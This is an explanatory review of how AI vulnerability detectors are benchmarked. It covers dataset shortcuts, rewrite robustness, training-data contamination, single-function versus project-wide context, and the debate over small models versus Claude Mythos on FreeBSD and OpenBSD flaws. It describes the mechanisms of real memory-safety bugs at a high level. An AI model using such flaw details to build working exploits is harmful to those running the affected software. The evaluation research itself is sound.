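A model trained on Big-Vul could learn patterns that are useless on other code. If most of the flawed functions in a dataset come from one project, that project's naming style predicts the label, and the way its programmers write comments might too. A classifier learns whatever separates flawed functions from the rest in its training data, whether or not those differences matter for security.

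Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, point out that Juliet's file names include the type of flaw, as in "CWE89_SQL_Injection". A model that sees the file name can identify the type of flaw without reading the code.

Risse and Böhme, whose paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, tested for such cues by changing code without changing what it does. They took five of the best openly available models from CodeXGLUE's public ranking, including the top two, and added a related model, GraphCodeBERT. They then rewrote the test functions in ten ways:

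- rename the function
- rename its parameters
- put the parameters in a different order
- insert code that never runs
- add a comment
- remove all comments
- add blank space
- move the body into a separate function
- define an extra function and call it
- paste in code from the training data as a comment.

An eleventh setting picked one of these rewrites at random for each function. None of the rewrites adds or removes a flaw, so a reliable detector should classify a function the same way before and after.

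Average accuracy on CodeXGLUE fell by 2.5 percentage points. Adding blank space and changing names made little difference, but reordering the parameters lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 10.6 points, depending on the model, and adding a function lowered it by 1.8 to 18.1. On a second dataset, VulDeePecker, average F1 fell by 4.3 points.

The usual remedy is to rewrite the training code too. When Risse and Böhme used the same rewrite for training and testing, the models recovered about two thirds of the lost performance on both datasets. When they trained with one rewrite and tested with another, the models did worse than with no rewriting, losing 3.2 points on CodeXGLUE and 5.9 on VulDeePecker. The models had apparently learned to ignore one particular change rather than learning what makes code unsafe. Training on a random mix of the other rewrites helped somewhat.

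Risse and Böhme then built VulnPatchPairs, which contains about 13,100 vulnerable functions from Devign and the repaired version of each. Models trained on the standard data averaged 65.7% accuracy on the standard test and 43.4% on the pairs. The best of them, VulBERTa, reached 52.7% on the pairs, and CodeBERT reached only 29.4%.

Guessing gives about 50%, so to score lower, CodeBERT must have detected some difference between the versions and used it to predict the opposite of the correct answer. Labelling errors wouldn't explain that score either, because they pull a good detector's accuracy towards 50% but not below it. Training on the pairs raised the average to 59.8%, which looks better given a limit of 68% to 84%, but those models scored only 55.9% on the standard test.

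These were all small, fine-tuned classifiers. *RustMizan* (2026), from Simon Fraser University and three other institutions, found a related weakness in newer models. Its benchmark has 173 flawed and repaired versions of Rust code from 42 real CVEs. The researchers gave four models a command line and asked them, among other things, to find the vulnerable lines. Misleading comments and names lowered the average F1 for this task from 21.0% to 15.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell furthest, from 23.2% to 12.8%, while the drops for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were small enough to be due to chance.

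### Testing on someone else's data

An independent test should expose a model that has learned the quirks of one dataset. Li, Bui and colleagues built such a test, BenchVul, with 50 vulnerable functions and their repairs for each of MITRE's 25 most dangerous weakness types. They merged seven public datasets, removed duplicates, and used language models to discard changes unrelated to security. Where a type had too few real examples, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write new ones and GPT-4o check them. One researcher reviewed every pair, then seven others checked a sample of 275 and judged 253 (92%) correct.

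The paper also introduces a training set, TitanVul, built from the same seven sources. One language model agent classified each change as a security fix or not, a second critiqued that classification, and a third gave the final rating. This left 38,863 vulnerable functions paired with their fixes, none of which appear in BenchVul.

The table gives UniXcoder's accuracy after training on several datasets. Guessing would score 0.5 on BenchVul.

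| Training data | Test from the same dataset | BenchVul | BenchVul, C and C++ only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 0.776 | 0.519 | 0.552 |
| CVEfixes | 0.713 | 0.607 | 0.621 |
| VulnPatchPairs | 0.595 | 0.523 | 0.517 |
| DiverseVul | 0.588 | 0.619 | 0.697 |
| TitanVul | 0.584 | 0.767 | 0.730 |

The model trained on Big-Vul had the highest score on its own dataset but the lowest on BenchVul, where it labelled nearly everything vulnerable. It caught 91% of the flaws, but only 51% of the samples it flagged were vulnerable. The last column shows that the change of programming language wasn't the main reason for the low score. More data didn't make up for lower quality, since training on all the public datasets combined gave 0.647 on BenchVul, well below the 0.767 from training on TitanVul.

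But TitanVul's rise from 0.584 to 0.767 also suggests that BenchVul is easier than ordinary code. BenchVul includes only flaws that a reader can recognise from one function, and language models helped choose or write them. Adding artificial examples to TitanVul raised the score to 0.874, but the generator that made them also produced part of BenchVul, so some of that gain may come from a shared style. BenchVul scores are good evidence that training on Big-Vul doesn't carry over to other code, but they are a poor estimate of how often a model would be right in a real project.

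### Has the model seen the answer?

Contamination means that test items or their answers are in a model's training data. Researchers who fine-tune a classifier can remove copies of the test from the fine-tuning data, but they can't do this for a general model such as GPT-5.4, which its developer has already trained on a large part of the public web. For a known CVE, the web contains the flawed code, the fix, the catalogue entry and often an article explaining all of them.

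It is hard to check whether a model has seen a benchmark before, because developers of closed models don't disclose their training data and statistical tests for whether a model has seen a text often give weak signals (*Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, 2026). *Sifting the Noise* (2026), a study of agents that filter out false alarms, gave three models only the file name of each case in the OWASP Benchmark and asked whether the code was vulnerable. Accuracy was between 49.8% and 51.6%, so the models hadn't linked the names to the answers, though they might still have recognised the code.

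Contamination can raise scores substantially. RustMizan deliberately trained three open models on its test items, and their F1 scores for finding the vulnerable lines rose by 47 to 72 points. It is unclear how much contamination happens by accident, and researchers have tried several ways to rule it out.

A benchmark can limit itself to flaws that became public after a model's training data ended. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) compared 314 Linux kernel flaws from before 2025 with 103 from 2025. Eight models averaged 44.3% accuracy on the older flaws and 44.7% on the newer ones, with refusals to answer counted as errors. There was no sign that memory helped. But the best of the eight scored only 52.1% overall, and most were small open models, so this is weak evidence about stronger ones.

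The same study found that models fine-tuned on public datasets had no consistent advantage on flaws whose CVE numbers were in the training data. Zibaeirad and Vieira estimate that 84% of the overlapping samples carried no usable signal, because the type label was wrong or the training portion didn't include the vulnerable function. But their counts for these two causes, 88 and 49 out of 281 samples, add up to at most 49%. A wrong type label also wouldn't stop a model from learning that the function is vulnerable.

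Szolnoki and Antal compared models' scores on 200 Java functions with their scores on the subset whose CVEs were newer than each model's training data. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.488 to 0.528 on the newer flaws, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.444 to 0.480. DeepSeek-v3's fell from 0.302 to 0.286 in their table, although they write that all four of the strongest models improved. Differences of this size mean little with so few functions, but older flaws again gave no clear advantage. The agents in *Sifting the Noise* reached an F1 of 95.5% on five C and C++ projects whose flaws and fixes were 10 to 12 months newer than the training data, so memory of those fixes can't explain their success.

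A recently published flaw may have sat in a public project for years before anyone reported it, so the model's training data may include the function but not the fix. Newer flaws may also be easier or harder than older ones, which can hide the effect of memorization or be mistaken for it. The test also goes out of date, because the next model's training data will probably include it.

**Renaming and paraphrase.** The aiXamine testing service, from the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), regularly renames the variables in its patching test and paraphrases the surrounding material. A model tested later may therefore get different wording, though the items come from the same pool of weakness types. This makes it harder to recite an answer word for word, but a model may still recognise the underlying problem and its solution. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research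 on language models, training on altered copies of test items can raise scores almost as much as training on unaltered ones. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites similar evidence for paraphrased and translated items, which standard filters miss.

RustMizan tested how well rewriting code removes the advantage of having seen it before. For three models deliberately trained on the test items, neutral rewrites such as new names and different loops removed most of the gain from that training. For the four models in the main test, the same kind of rewrite lowered the average F1 by only 0.5 points, from 21.0%. This is the best evidence so far that contamination has little effect on recent models' scores on this kind of task, although it covers only 42 CVEs and one run per item. There was still some sign of memory, since in one case Gemini 3.1 Pro named the CVE and referred to specific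 line numbers that were not in its instructions.

A benchmark's owner can keep the questions unpublished so that models can't learn them from the web. But if the owner made them from public fix commits, the original code and its repair are still public. Testing a closed model also usually requires sending the questions to the company that runs it. Outsiders can't audit unpublished labels either. This is a serious drawback because outsiders have found many errors in public datasets.

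Korda and Evron test their system on flaws that nobody has reported yet, so a model can't have memorized a published answer, though it may have seen a similar flaw elsewhere. But there is no list of all the flaws in the code, so researchers can check the ones a model reports but can't tell how many it missed.

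## Can a flaw be judged from a single function?

A test that shows a model one function and asks for a verdict assumes that the function contains enough information to decide. `greet` doesn't. It overflows when a name is longer than 23 characters, and whether it ever receives such a name depends on the code that calls it. A careful caller would check the length first:

```c
if (strlen(input) < 24) {
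    greet(input);
}
```

If every caller of `greet` passes only names that fit in the buffer, the program is safe. If one caller passes unchecked user input, the same ten lines are a vulnerability. Someone who sees only `greet` can tell that it is risky, but not whether the program is vulnerable.

### How often one function is enough

*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024; published at the ISSTA software testing conference in 2025) examined how common this assumption is and how often it holds. It identified 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection in leading software engineering and security venues from 2020 to 2024. In 88% of these papers, and 95% of those from 2024, the task was to decide whether a single function was vulnerable without any other context. Only 10 papers used larger units such as whole files, commits or repositories.

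*LLMs in Software Security* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in 58 studies of language models. Most of the datasets covered single functions or files, and few studies dealt with flaws that depend on several files.

To test the assumption that a flaw can be judged from a single function, Risse and colleagues drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three popular datasets: Big-Vul, Devign and DiverseVul. Two security researchers independently read each function, its fix commit and any CVE record, and resolved their disagreements by discussion. The work took more than 150 hours. About half of the functions were mislabelled, which left 151 real flaws. For each one, the researchers asked whether a reader could identify the flaw from the function alone.

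The answer was no for all 151. The table adds up the missing information across the three datasets.

| What the reader would need to know | Functions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What another function does or returns | 73 | 48% |
| What values the callers pass in | 64 | 42% |
| The value of a global variable or macro | 9 | 6% |
| How the program defines a data type | 3 | 2% |
| Something about the computer it runs on | 2 | 1% |

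`greet` belongs in the second row, as does a function from TensorFlow Lite, a machine learning library, that divides by a number its caller supplies. The function crashes if that number is zero, but its code doesn't show whether any caller can pass a zero.

The researchers also took 30 functions labelled safe from each dataset and tried to invent reasonable surrounding code that would make them vulnerable. They succeeded for 82 of the 90.

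This second result is weaker evidence against snippet tests than it looks. Even the repaired `greet` could fail by this standard, because a caller might pass it text with no closing zero. A reader can also judge better than chance without being certain, since an unchecked copy is more likely to be a real flaw than a checked one. The missing context must limit even a perfect reader's score, but Risse and colleagues don't estimate that limit.

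*Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) found more self-contained flaws. It gave Claude Opus 4.8 the code of 138 vulnerable functions, each with a summary of its confirmed flaw, and asked whether the function alone was enough for a verdict. The model classified 99 (72%) as requiring outside evidence and the other 39 as self-contained. At that rate, Risse and colleagues should have found about 43 self-contained flaws among their 151, so chance can't explain why they found none.

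The two counts used different code and probably different standards of proof. A strict reader of `greet` would check whether any caller can pass a long name, while a lenient one would assume that some caller eventually will, since the function has no length check. Claude Opus 4.8 seems to have been more lenient about callers, because it named checks in the calling code as the missing evidence in only 19% of the cases that needed context. The summary of the flaw may also have made some functions look more self-contained than they were.

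### High scores from word counts

If the functions lack the necessary information, it is odd that classifiers score so well on them. Risse and colleagues suspected that the datasets contain shortcuts, so they trained a simple classifier only on how often each word appears in a function. It has no information about word order, so it can't tell whether a length check comes before or after a copy. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

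| Dataset and measure | Word counts only | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul, F1 | 86% | 96% |
| Devign, F1 | 62% | 68% |
| Devign, accuracy | 63% | 68% |
| DiverseVul, F1 | 11% | 48% |

The F1 of 86% on Big-Vul is the most damaging result, because only 4.5% of the dataset's functions are labelled vulnerable and no classifier could reach that score just by favouring one answer.

The F1 for Devign is much less impressive. About 48% of its functions are labeled vulnerable, so calling every function vulnerable would give an F1 of 65%, which is higher than the word-count classifier's score and close to the best published one. The accuracy figure is better evidence of a shortcut, because always answering "safe" would give only 52%. Word counts did badly on DiverseVul, so that dataset may contain fewer shortcuts of this kind.

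Risse and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't prove the best classifiers use these shortcuts. Their result also applies mainly to classifiers trained and tested on the same dataset. A general model that is only prompted hasn't been trained in the same way to associate words with Big-Vul's labels. Paired tests should also remove most of the shortcut.

Risse and colleagues suggest several replacements for the yes-or-no question. A test could let the model decline to answer, though by their count it would have to decline almost every time. The test could also supply the whole repository. Or it could ask the model to state the conditions under which the function would be vulnerable. For `greet`, a good answer would be "when a caller passes more than 23 characters", which a reader can work out from the function alone.

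### The case for snippet tests

The simplest argument for snippet tests is that they are cheap. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on hundreds of functions, many of them in several formats, for a total of $7.23. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one scan of a project with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, cost $9.67 on average.

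Snippet tests are also easier to repeat, because every model gets the same input. An agent chooses what to read, so two runs can cover different code. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 agent setups twice on the same program. Of the flaws each setup found across its two runs, only 35% to 83% turned up in both. However, Ullah and colleagues found that a model can give different answers even when the input is the same.

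Another argument for snippet tests is that they separate judging code from searching for it. Li, Jiang and colleagues describe a memory leak, a failure to release memory the program no longer needs, in a file of more than 17,000 lines. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, both missed it because neither identified the project's own function for allocating memory. Their failure doesn't show whether they would have recognised the leak if given the right function, but a snippet test could. However, whoever writes a snippet test has already done the searching, so the 2026 tests that gave small models only the flawed functions from FreeBSD and OpenBSD don't show whether those models could have found the functions themselves. The word-count result also shows that a test can isolate a different skill from the one its builders intended.

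Some flaws can be judged from a single function. Static analysis researchers call a bug "manifest" if they can report it without assuming anything about the callers, and "latent" if they can't. Li, Jiang and colleagues give an example from the image software ImageMagick that is close to a manifest bug. A function allocates memory, and one branch returns before reaching the line that releases that memory. The mistake is entirely inside this function, although a reader has to know which call allocates the memory. Claude Code missed this bug too, because it relied on the later release, which the early return skips.

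A benchmark could include only local flaws, as BenchVul does. But such flaws seem to be rare in the popular datasets, and a model's score on them would be weak evidence of how well it handles other flaws.

The last argument is that a snippet test only has to measure one part of a larger system, and the rest can supply the context. This argument holds only if models use that context well.

### Does more context help?

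Context helps most when it contains the specific fact needed to judge whether the code is flawed. Adding neighbouring code in bulk has had mixed results, and smaller models showed the clearest declines in performance.

*VULPO* (2025) gives an example from the Linux kernel. A driver calls a function that builds a string, then uses the result without checking whether it is null. The call can fail because a function deeper in the chain returns a null pointer when memory runs out, but nothing in the driver shows this. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, consistently classified such code as safe when given only the driver function. It identified the missing check when it was also given the code of the called functions.

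Lira and colleagues tested whether this works in general, using 509 flaws in C, C++ and Python. They showed four inexpensive models each flawed function alone, with the functions it calls, or with the functions that call it. The table gives the share of functions that each model judged vulnerable.

| Model | Function alone | With called functions | With callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 97.9% | 97.7% |
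| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.5% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 90.7% | 83.5% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 75.6% | 54.0% | 69.2% |

The columns cover somewhat different functions, because the researchers couldn't extract callers or called functions for every function. But the pattern holds when the same functions are compared. GPT-4.1 Mini fell from 73.8% to 54.0% when it also saw the called functions, and GPT-5 Mini fell from 87.8% to 77.0% when it also saw the callers. The extra code nearly doubled the length of the C prompts, but no model did significantly better with it than with the function alone. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) likewise reports that simply adding context doesn't overcome the limits of single-function detection.

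However, every function in Lira and colleagues' test was vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%. The context may have distracted the two GPT models, or it may have made them more cautious about raising an alarm, which would improve their results on safe code. Without safe functions, the test can't distinguish these explanations, and the near-perfect scores of the other two models don't show that they could tell flawed code from safe code.

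The models' explanations are some evidence that a flaw can be judged from a single function. One practitioner graded explanations for 251 functions shown alone, and Claude Haiku 4.5 got full marks on 93.6% of them, which suggests that it usually found the right flaw without any context. But GPT-4.1 Mini's explanations were correct for 91% of the functions, although it had called only 76% of functions vulnerable. Either the grading was lenient or the sample over-represented flaws that the models had caught.

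Galea Curmi and Wilde studied context in a more realistic setting in October 2026. Their agents reviewed about 150 files from one TypeScript program, whose flaws were not public at the time. The agents got a minimal prompt in one condition, and in another they got a detailed prompt with a list of flaw types and advice on avoiding false alarms. A further condition added a map of which functions call each other and where data flows, generated with CodeQL, a static analysis tool. The table shows confirmed security flaws per run, averaged over two runs.

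| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

Galea Curmi and Wilde's headline result compares the first column with the last, so it measures the combined effect of the detailed prompt and the map. The three cheaper models found 20% to 96% more flaws, and GPT-5.5 did not improve. Compared with the detailed prompt alone, the map helped only Gemma, the smallest model, and it also raised Gemma's share of false reports from 21% to 33%.

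GLM-5.1's count fell from 71.5 with the detailed prompt alone to 42.0 with the map. The map may have distracted the model, but the model may also have done less work, since a run cost $70.80 without the map and $24.10 with it. The cost gap was similar for Composer-2.5. The small differences for GPT-5.5 could be noise, as each condition had only two runs.

Strong agents can also benefit from the right context. Li, Jiang and colleagues gave several tools a list of the functions that each project uses to allocate and release memory, then retested them on 50 known memory leaks. Codex found 45 leaks, up from 34, and Claude Code found 48, up from 40. CodeQL, which uses no language model, found 28, up from 3. The list was correct and covered exactly what these flaws depend on, but someone scanning an unfamiliar project would first have to work out which functions belong on it.

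### Longer code

Added context also makes the input longer, which can itself be a problem. In *CTX-Coder* (AAAI 2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues built CTX-Vul, a dataset of 5,781 vulnerable and 10,065 safe C and C++ functions, with 5 to 10 related functions for each vulnerable one. They trained several open models on 80% of the data, tested them on the rest, and grouped the results by total number of lines. A model got credit for a flaw only if it named the correct type.

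| Model | F1, under 150 lines | F1, 150–299 lines | F1, 300 lines or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 (7B) | 0.665 | 0.389 | 0.278 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.708 | 0.420 | 0.358 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 0.768 | 0.583 | 0.545 |
| CTX-Coder (10B) | 0.844 | 0.802 | 0.595 |

CTX-Coder is the researchers' own model. It reads the function as text but converts related functions into numerical representations, which extra layers in the network can use as needed. This kept its score nearly level up to 300 lines. Beyond that, its score was 29.5% lower than on short code, about the same as Qwen 2.5's drop of 29.0%.

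Length may not be the only cause of these declines, because flaws in long code may also be harder or of different types. All the models had access to the related functions, so the experiment compares ways of supplying context but doesn't show how the models would have done without that context.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also cite earlier research in which accuracy dropped below 5% once code exceeded 300 lines. Even the weakest model in their table does far better, but the earlier research asked models to locate the vulnerable line, which is harder than judging whether the code as a whole is vulnerable. All the models in the table are also small and old by late 2026 standards, so their decline is a poor guide to how current frontier models handle a few hundred lines.

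### Searching whole projects

A tool with access to a whole project can look up any context it needs. Li, Jiang and colleagues first posted their study of such tools in January 2026 and later extended it with newer models. The study covers Codex and Claude Code, five specialised detectors that combine a language model with a fixed analysis procedure, and four traditional static analysers.

The researchers ran the tools on projects with 265 known flaws of eight CWE types, 110 in C or C++ and 155 in Java. They then ran the tools on recent versions of 24 open-source projects or parts of projects, and estimated how many of the warnings were false. The table shows results for the two agents and CodeQL.

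| Tool | C/C++ flaws found | Java flaws found | Warnings in the 24 projects | False alarms | Average model cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 66 of 110 | 99 of 155 | 44 | 20% | $5.38 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 65 of 110 | 127 of 155 | 131 | 79% | $9.67 |
| CodeQL | 15 of 110 | 22 of 155 | 6,874 | 85% of a sample | None |

Claude Code found more of the known flaws, but Codex raised far fewer false alarms on the current projects. The researchers labeled 35 of Codex's 44 warnings as real, compared with 28 of Claude Code's 131. Codex made more than 50% more tool calls per warning, which may explain some of the difference.

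Codex also labelled the warnings as real or false, including its own. The researchers checked 621 of its labels by hand and agreed with 94% of them. They sampled up to five real and five false warnings per tool and project, which should have covered all 44 of Codex's own. The results on known flaws are less reliable because the models may have seen the fixes during training and the researchers ran each setup only once.

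The specialised detectors did much worse than the agents overall, even when they used the same GPT-5.4 model. RepoAudit, which follows possible paths through the code, found 2 of the 110 C and C++ flaws, and KNighter, which writes checking rules based on past fixes, found none. INFERROI, which looks only for unreleased resources in Java, was the exception and found 33 of 50. On the current projects, between 79% and 100% of the specialised tools' warnings were false. Li, Jiang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to rigid procedures, which leave the model little freedom to look for what it needs.

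Even at this scale, missing context still caused about 15% of the 5,896 false alarms that the researchers classified across all tools, and 19% of Claude Code's. In one case from the Linux kernel, Claude Code reported a memory leak because a function could return without releasing memory it had allocated. But the function's caller handles that failure and releases the memory. Claude Code could have opened the caller, but it judged the function much as it would have judged a snippet. The largest cause, at 63%, was mistaking harmless code for something dangerous, such as treating an ordinary variable as a pointer that might be null.

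Project-scale scans varied widely in cost and running time. RepoAudit averaged $173 per project with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reached $1,248 on one, while LLMDFA, another specialised detector, averaged 33 hours per project with GPT-4. The agents took about 15 minutes. Their total cost divided by the number of warnings that proved real was about $3.70 per flaw for Codex and $8.30 for Claude Code, excluding the cost of paying a developer to sort the real warnings from the false ones.

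## Did small models match Claude Mythos when shown only the flawed function?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws by searching whole codebases, and it restricted access to the model. Within two days a security company reported that small, cheap models could spot some of the same flaws, but it had shown those models only the flawed functions. Much of the argument that followed was about whether spotting a flaw in one function is the same as finding it in an operating system.

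Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks" in their technical announcement, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Later tests usually used two of their examples, a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's code for sharing files over a network and a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD's network code. Anthropic (2026), which sells access to its models, launched Project Glasswing the same day to secure important software with partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

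Mythos had some help with its search. Claude first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug, and Mythos started with the most likely ones. It worked as an agent and could run the program to test its ideas. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces Anthropic's summary of the instruction: "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The instruction did not name a function or a kind of flaw to look for.

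### AISLE's test on single functions

The reply came from AISLE, whose main product is an AI system that finds and fixes flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder and chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, gave eight models the flawed FreeBSD function in a single request, without tools. The prompt explained that the function handles login credentials that arrive over the network and that the sender states their length.

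The FreeBSD flaw is the same kind as the one in `greet`. The function copies data into a 128-byte buffer without checking that it fits. All eight models found the overflow, including GPT-OSS-20b, which uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Seven calculated that the buffer had 96 bytes left for the data. Only DeepSeek R1 gave the correct figure, 88, but Fort reasonably counted all eight as successes.

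The OpenBSD flaw is harder because it has three parts. The code doesn't check a number from the network against its lower limit. A comparison then gives the wrong result if two numbers are so far apart that the arithmetic wraps around, like an odometer passing its highest reading. As a result, the program can use a null pointer. In his prompt, Fort told the models to consider how the comparison behaves "with sequence number wraparound", which revealed the second part.

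Even with this hint, results varied widely. Fort gave GPT-OSS-120b an A+ for explaining the whole flaw and proposing essentially the same fix as OpenBSD's developers. Kimi K2 got an A− and the other six got between B+ and F. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on the FreeBSD function, labeled the OpenBSD code secure.

Fort also tested more than 25 models on a safe Java snippet from the OWASP Benchmark. The snippet appears to put user input into a database query, but the program discards the input first. Several small models noticed this and many larger ones did not, which Fort described as close to "inverse scaling", though one snippet is weak evidence for such a trend. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right in all three of their runs, while GPT-OSS-120b, which had done especially well on the OpenBSD test, was wrong. Fort first ran this test in May 2025 and notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet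 4.6 now pass it.

### The repaired function

After Fort published his results, Chase Brower pointed out on X that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability when given the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort called this "a very fair test" and added a follow-up on 9 April, in which he ran six models three times each on both the flawed and repaired versions. The last column of the table below gives the models' earlier OpenBSD grades.

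| Model | Flawed FreeBSD function: flaw found | Repaired function: judged safe | OpenBSD grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |

Recall was 100%, but the false positive rate was 67% (12 of 18 runs on safe code). Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. A model that always answered "vulnerable" would have matched GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 on this test, so their perfect detection of the original flaw is weak evidence that they understood it.

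These three models' results also show that a model's accuracy on one safe snippet does little to predict its accuracy on another. All three had correctly judged the Java snippet safe, while GPT-OSS-120b had got it wrong.

The most common bad argument was that the data's stated length could be negative and so pass the new check. Missing context only partly explains this mistake. FreeBSD defines the length as a number that can't be negative, but the definition is in another file. However, Fort points out that C would convert a negative length to a very large positive number before the comparison, so the check would still catch it. The models could have worked that out from the function alone.

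### What AISLE concluded, and what others took from it

Fort concluded that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". He meant that a company's lasting advantage comes from the software and expertise that direct the models and check their findings, and that much of the ability to find flaws was already widely available. He saw the false alarms on the repaired function as further support, since the system has to catch them.

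He gave the models the right function and often a hint, so he called their results an "upper bound" on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. He also wrote that he had not tested them as agents and that Mythos was almost certainly very capable. He defended the method by arguing that a good scanning system would narrow the search and give the model similar context anyway.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* mainly objects that other people cited AISLE's test as if someone could point a cheap model at a large codebase, ask for security problems and get the same flaws as Mythos. Fort had neither tested nor claimed that. According to the essay, the writers who cited the test included the commentators Gary Marcus and Cal Newport and the security expert Bruce Schneier, an adviser to AISLE, who used it as his main evidence for calling Mythos "marketing hype".

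### The same flaws without hints

On 17 April Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, published a test closer to that situation, *Needles and haystacks* (2026). Its researchers gave five models the whole file containing each flaw, with a plain request to find the vulnerability. They then repeated the test with only the flawed function. Each model had eight runs per flaw in each setting. The table shows the results for one closed model and one that Semgrep counts as open-source.

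| Flaw and code shown | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD, whole file | 7 runs mentioned the right function, but not as the main finding; 1 missed it | 1 run mentioned the right function, but not as the main finding; 7 missed it |
| FreeBSD, function alone | 8 runs got partial credit | 6 runs got partial credit, 1 gave no mechanism, 1 was empty |
| OpenBSD, whole file | 8 runs missed it | 1 run explained two of the three parts; 7 mentioned the right function, but not as the main finding |
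| OpenBSD, function alone | 1 run explained all three parts, 7 explained two | 1 run explained all three parts, 7 explained two |

Semgrep wrote that none of the five models found either flaw without "extremely revealing hints", and that none reliably gave the correct main finding even when shown only the function. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* also describes the function-level results as mostly failures. But Semgrep's run-by-run tables show partial credit in most of these runs. On the OpenBSD function, 29 of 40 runs identified at least two of the three parts. On the FreeBSD function, 25 of 40 identified a problem with how the code rounds the data's length, but none gave the details Semgrep required for full credit.

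Whether this counts as failure depends on the standard. A report that identifies OpenBSD's missing check and the null pointer would probably be useful to a developer, even if it didn't explain the wraparound. It would get no credit under ChainVul's rule, which requires every condition in the chain.

Semgrep's lowest passing grade for FreeBSD meant little, though. It required a model only to name the right function as its main finding, without explaining the flaw, and a model shown only one function could hardly name another. All eight of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs on the FreeBSD function earned this grade, but on the OpenBSD function it identified none of the three parts in any run. Semgrep also didn't test repaired code, so its results can't show how often these models would have reported the same flaw after it was fixed.

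The OpenBSD results suggest that Fort's hint mattered. Without it, models identified the wraparound in only 4 of Semgrep's 40 function-level runs, and in one of those DeepSeek R1 still classified the code as safe. Models identified the missing check in 32 runs. Fort's prompt had therefore supplied the wraparound, the part that models were least likely to find themselves. Nobody ran the same models with and without the hint, so the size of its effect is unknown.

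Four of the five models did far better with the function alone than with the whole file. With the whole file, only 3 of 80 runs made the right function their main finding and explained either at least two parts of the OpenBSD flaw or the rounding problem in FreeBSD. With the function alone, 54 of 80 met the same standard, including two doubtful runs by DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no such run in either setting. Semgrep describes discovery as "orders of magnitude harder than verification". In this test the difference was 18-fold, a little more than one order of magnitude, and the function-only runs did not have to locate the flawed function.

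Semgrep's whole-file scores may also be too low. A run counted as a miss if its main finding was in another function, even if that finding was a real flaw. AISLE later found another bug in the same part of FreeBSD, so some of the misses may have been correct reports of other bugs.

### AISLE scans whole codebases

Fort answered the objection about hand-picked functions with nano-analyzer, a simple scanner. *System Over Model* explains that the scanner gives every source file to a cheap model. The model writes a security briefing on the file in one request and looks for flaws in another, guided by examples of common memory errors. It then reviews each finding in several rounds. In these rounds, it can search the rest of the project for a word or name.

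Fort first ran the scanner on the 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw, before and after the repair. Three of the six models had also been tested in his function-level follow-up, so their results can be compared.

| Model | Flaw found, function alone | Flaw found, scanner on whole file | Repair accepted, function alone | Repair accepted, scanner on whole file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
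| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The scanner missed the flaw more often than the single request had, but it stopped GPT-OSS-20b's false alarms about the repair. This supports Fort's claim that the surrounding system matters. However, "accepted" means only that the scanner didn't report this flaw in the repaired file. The scanner may have raised other false alarms, which the test didn't count.

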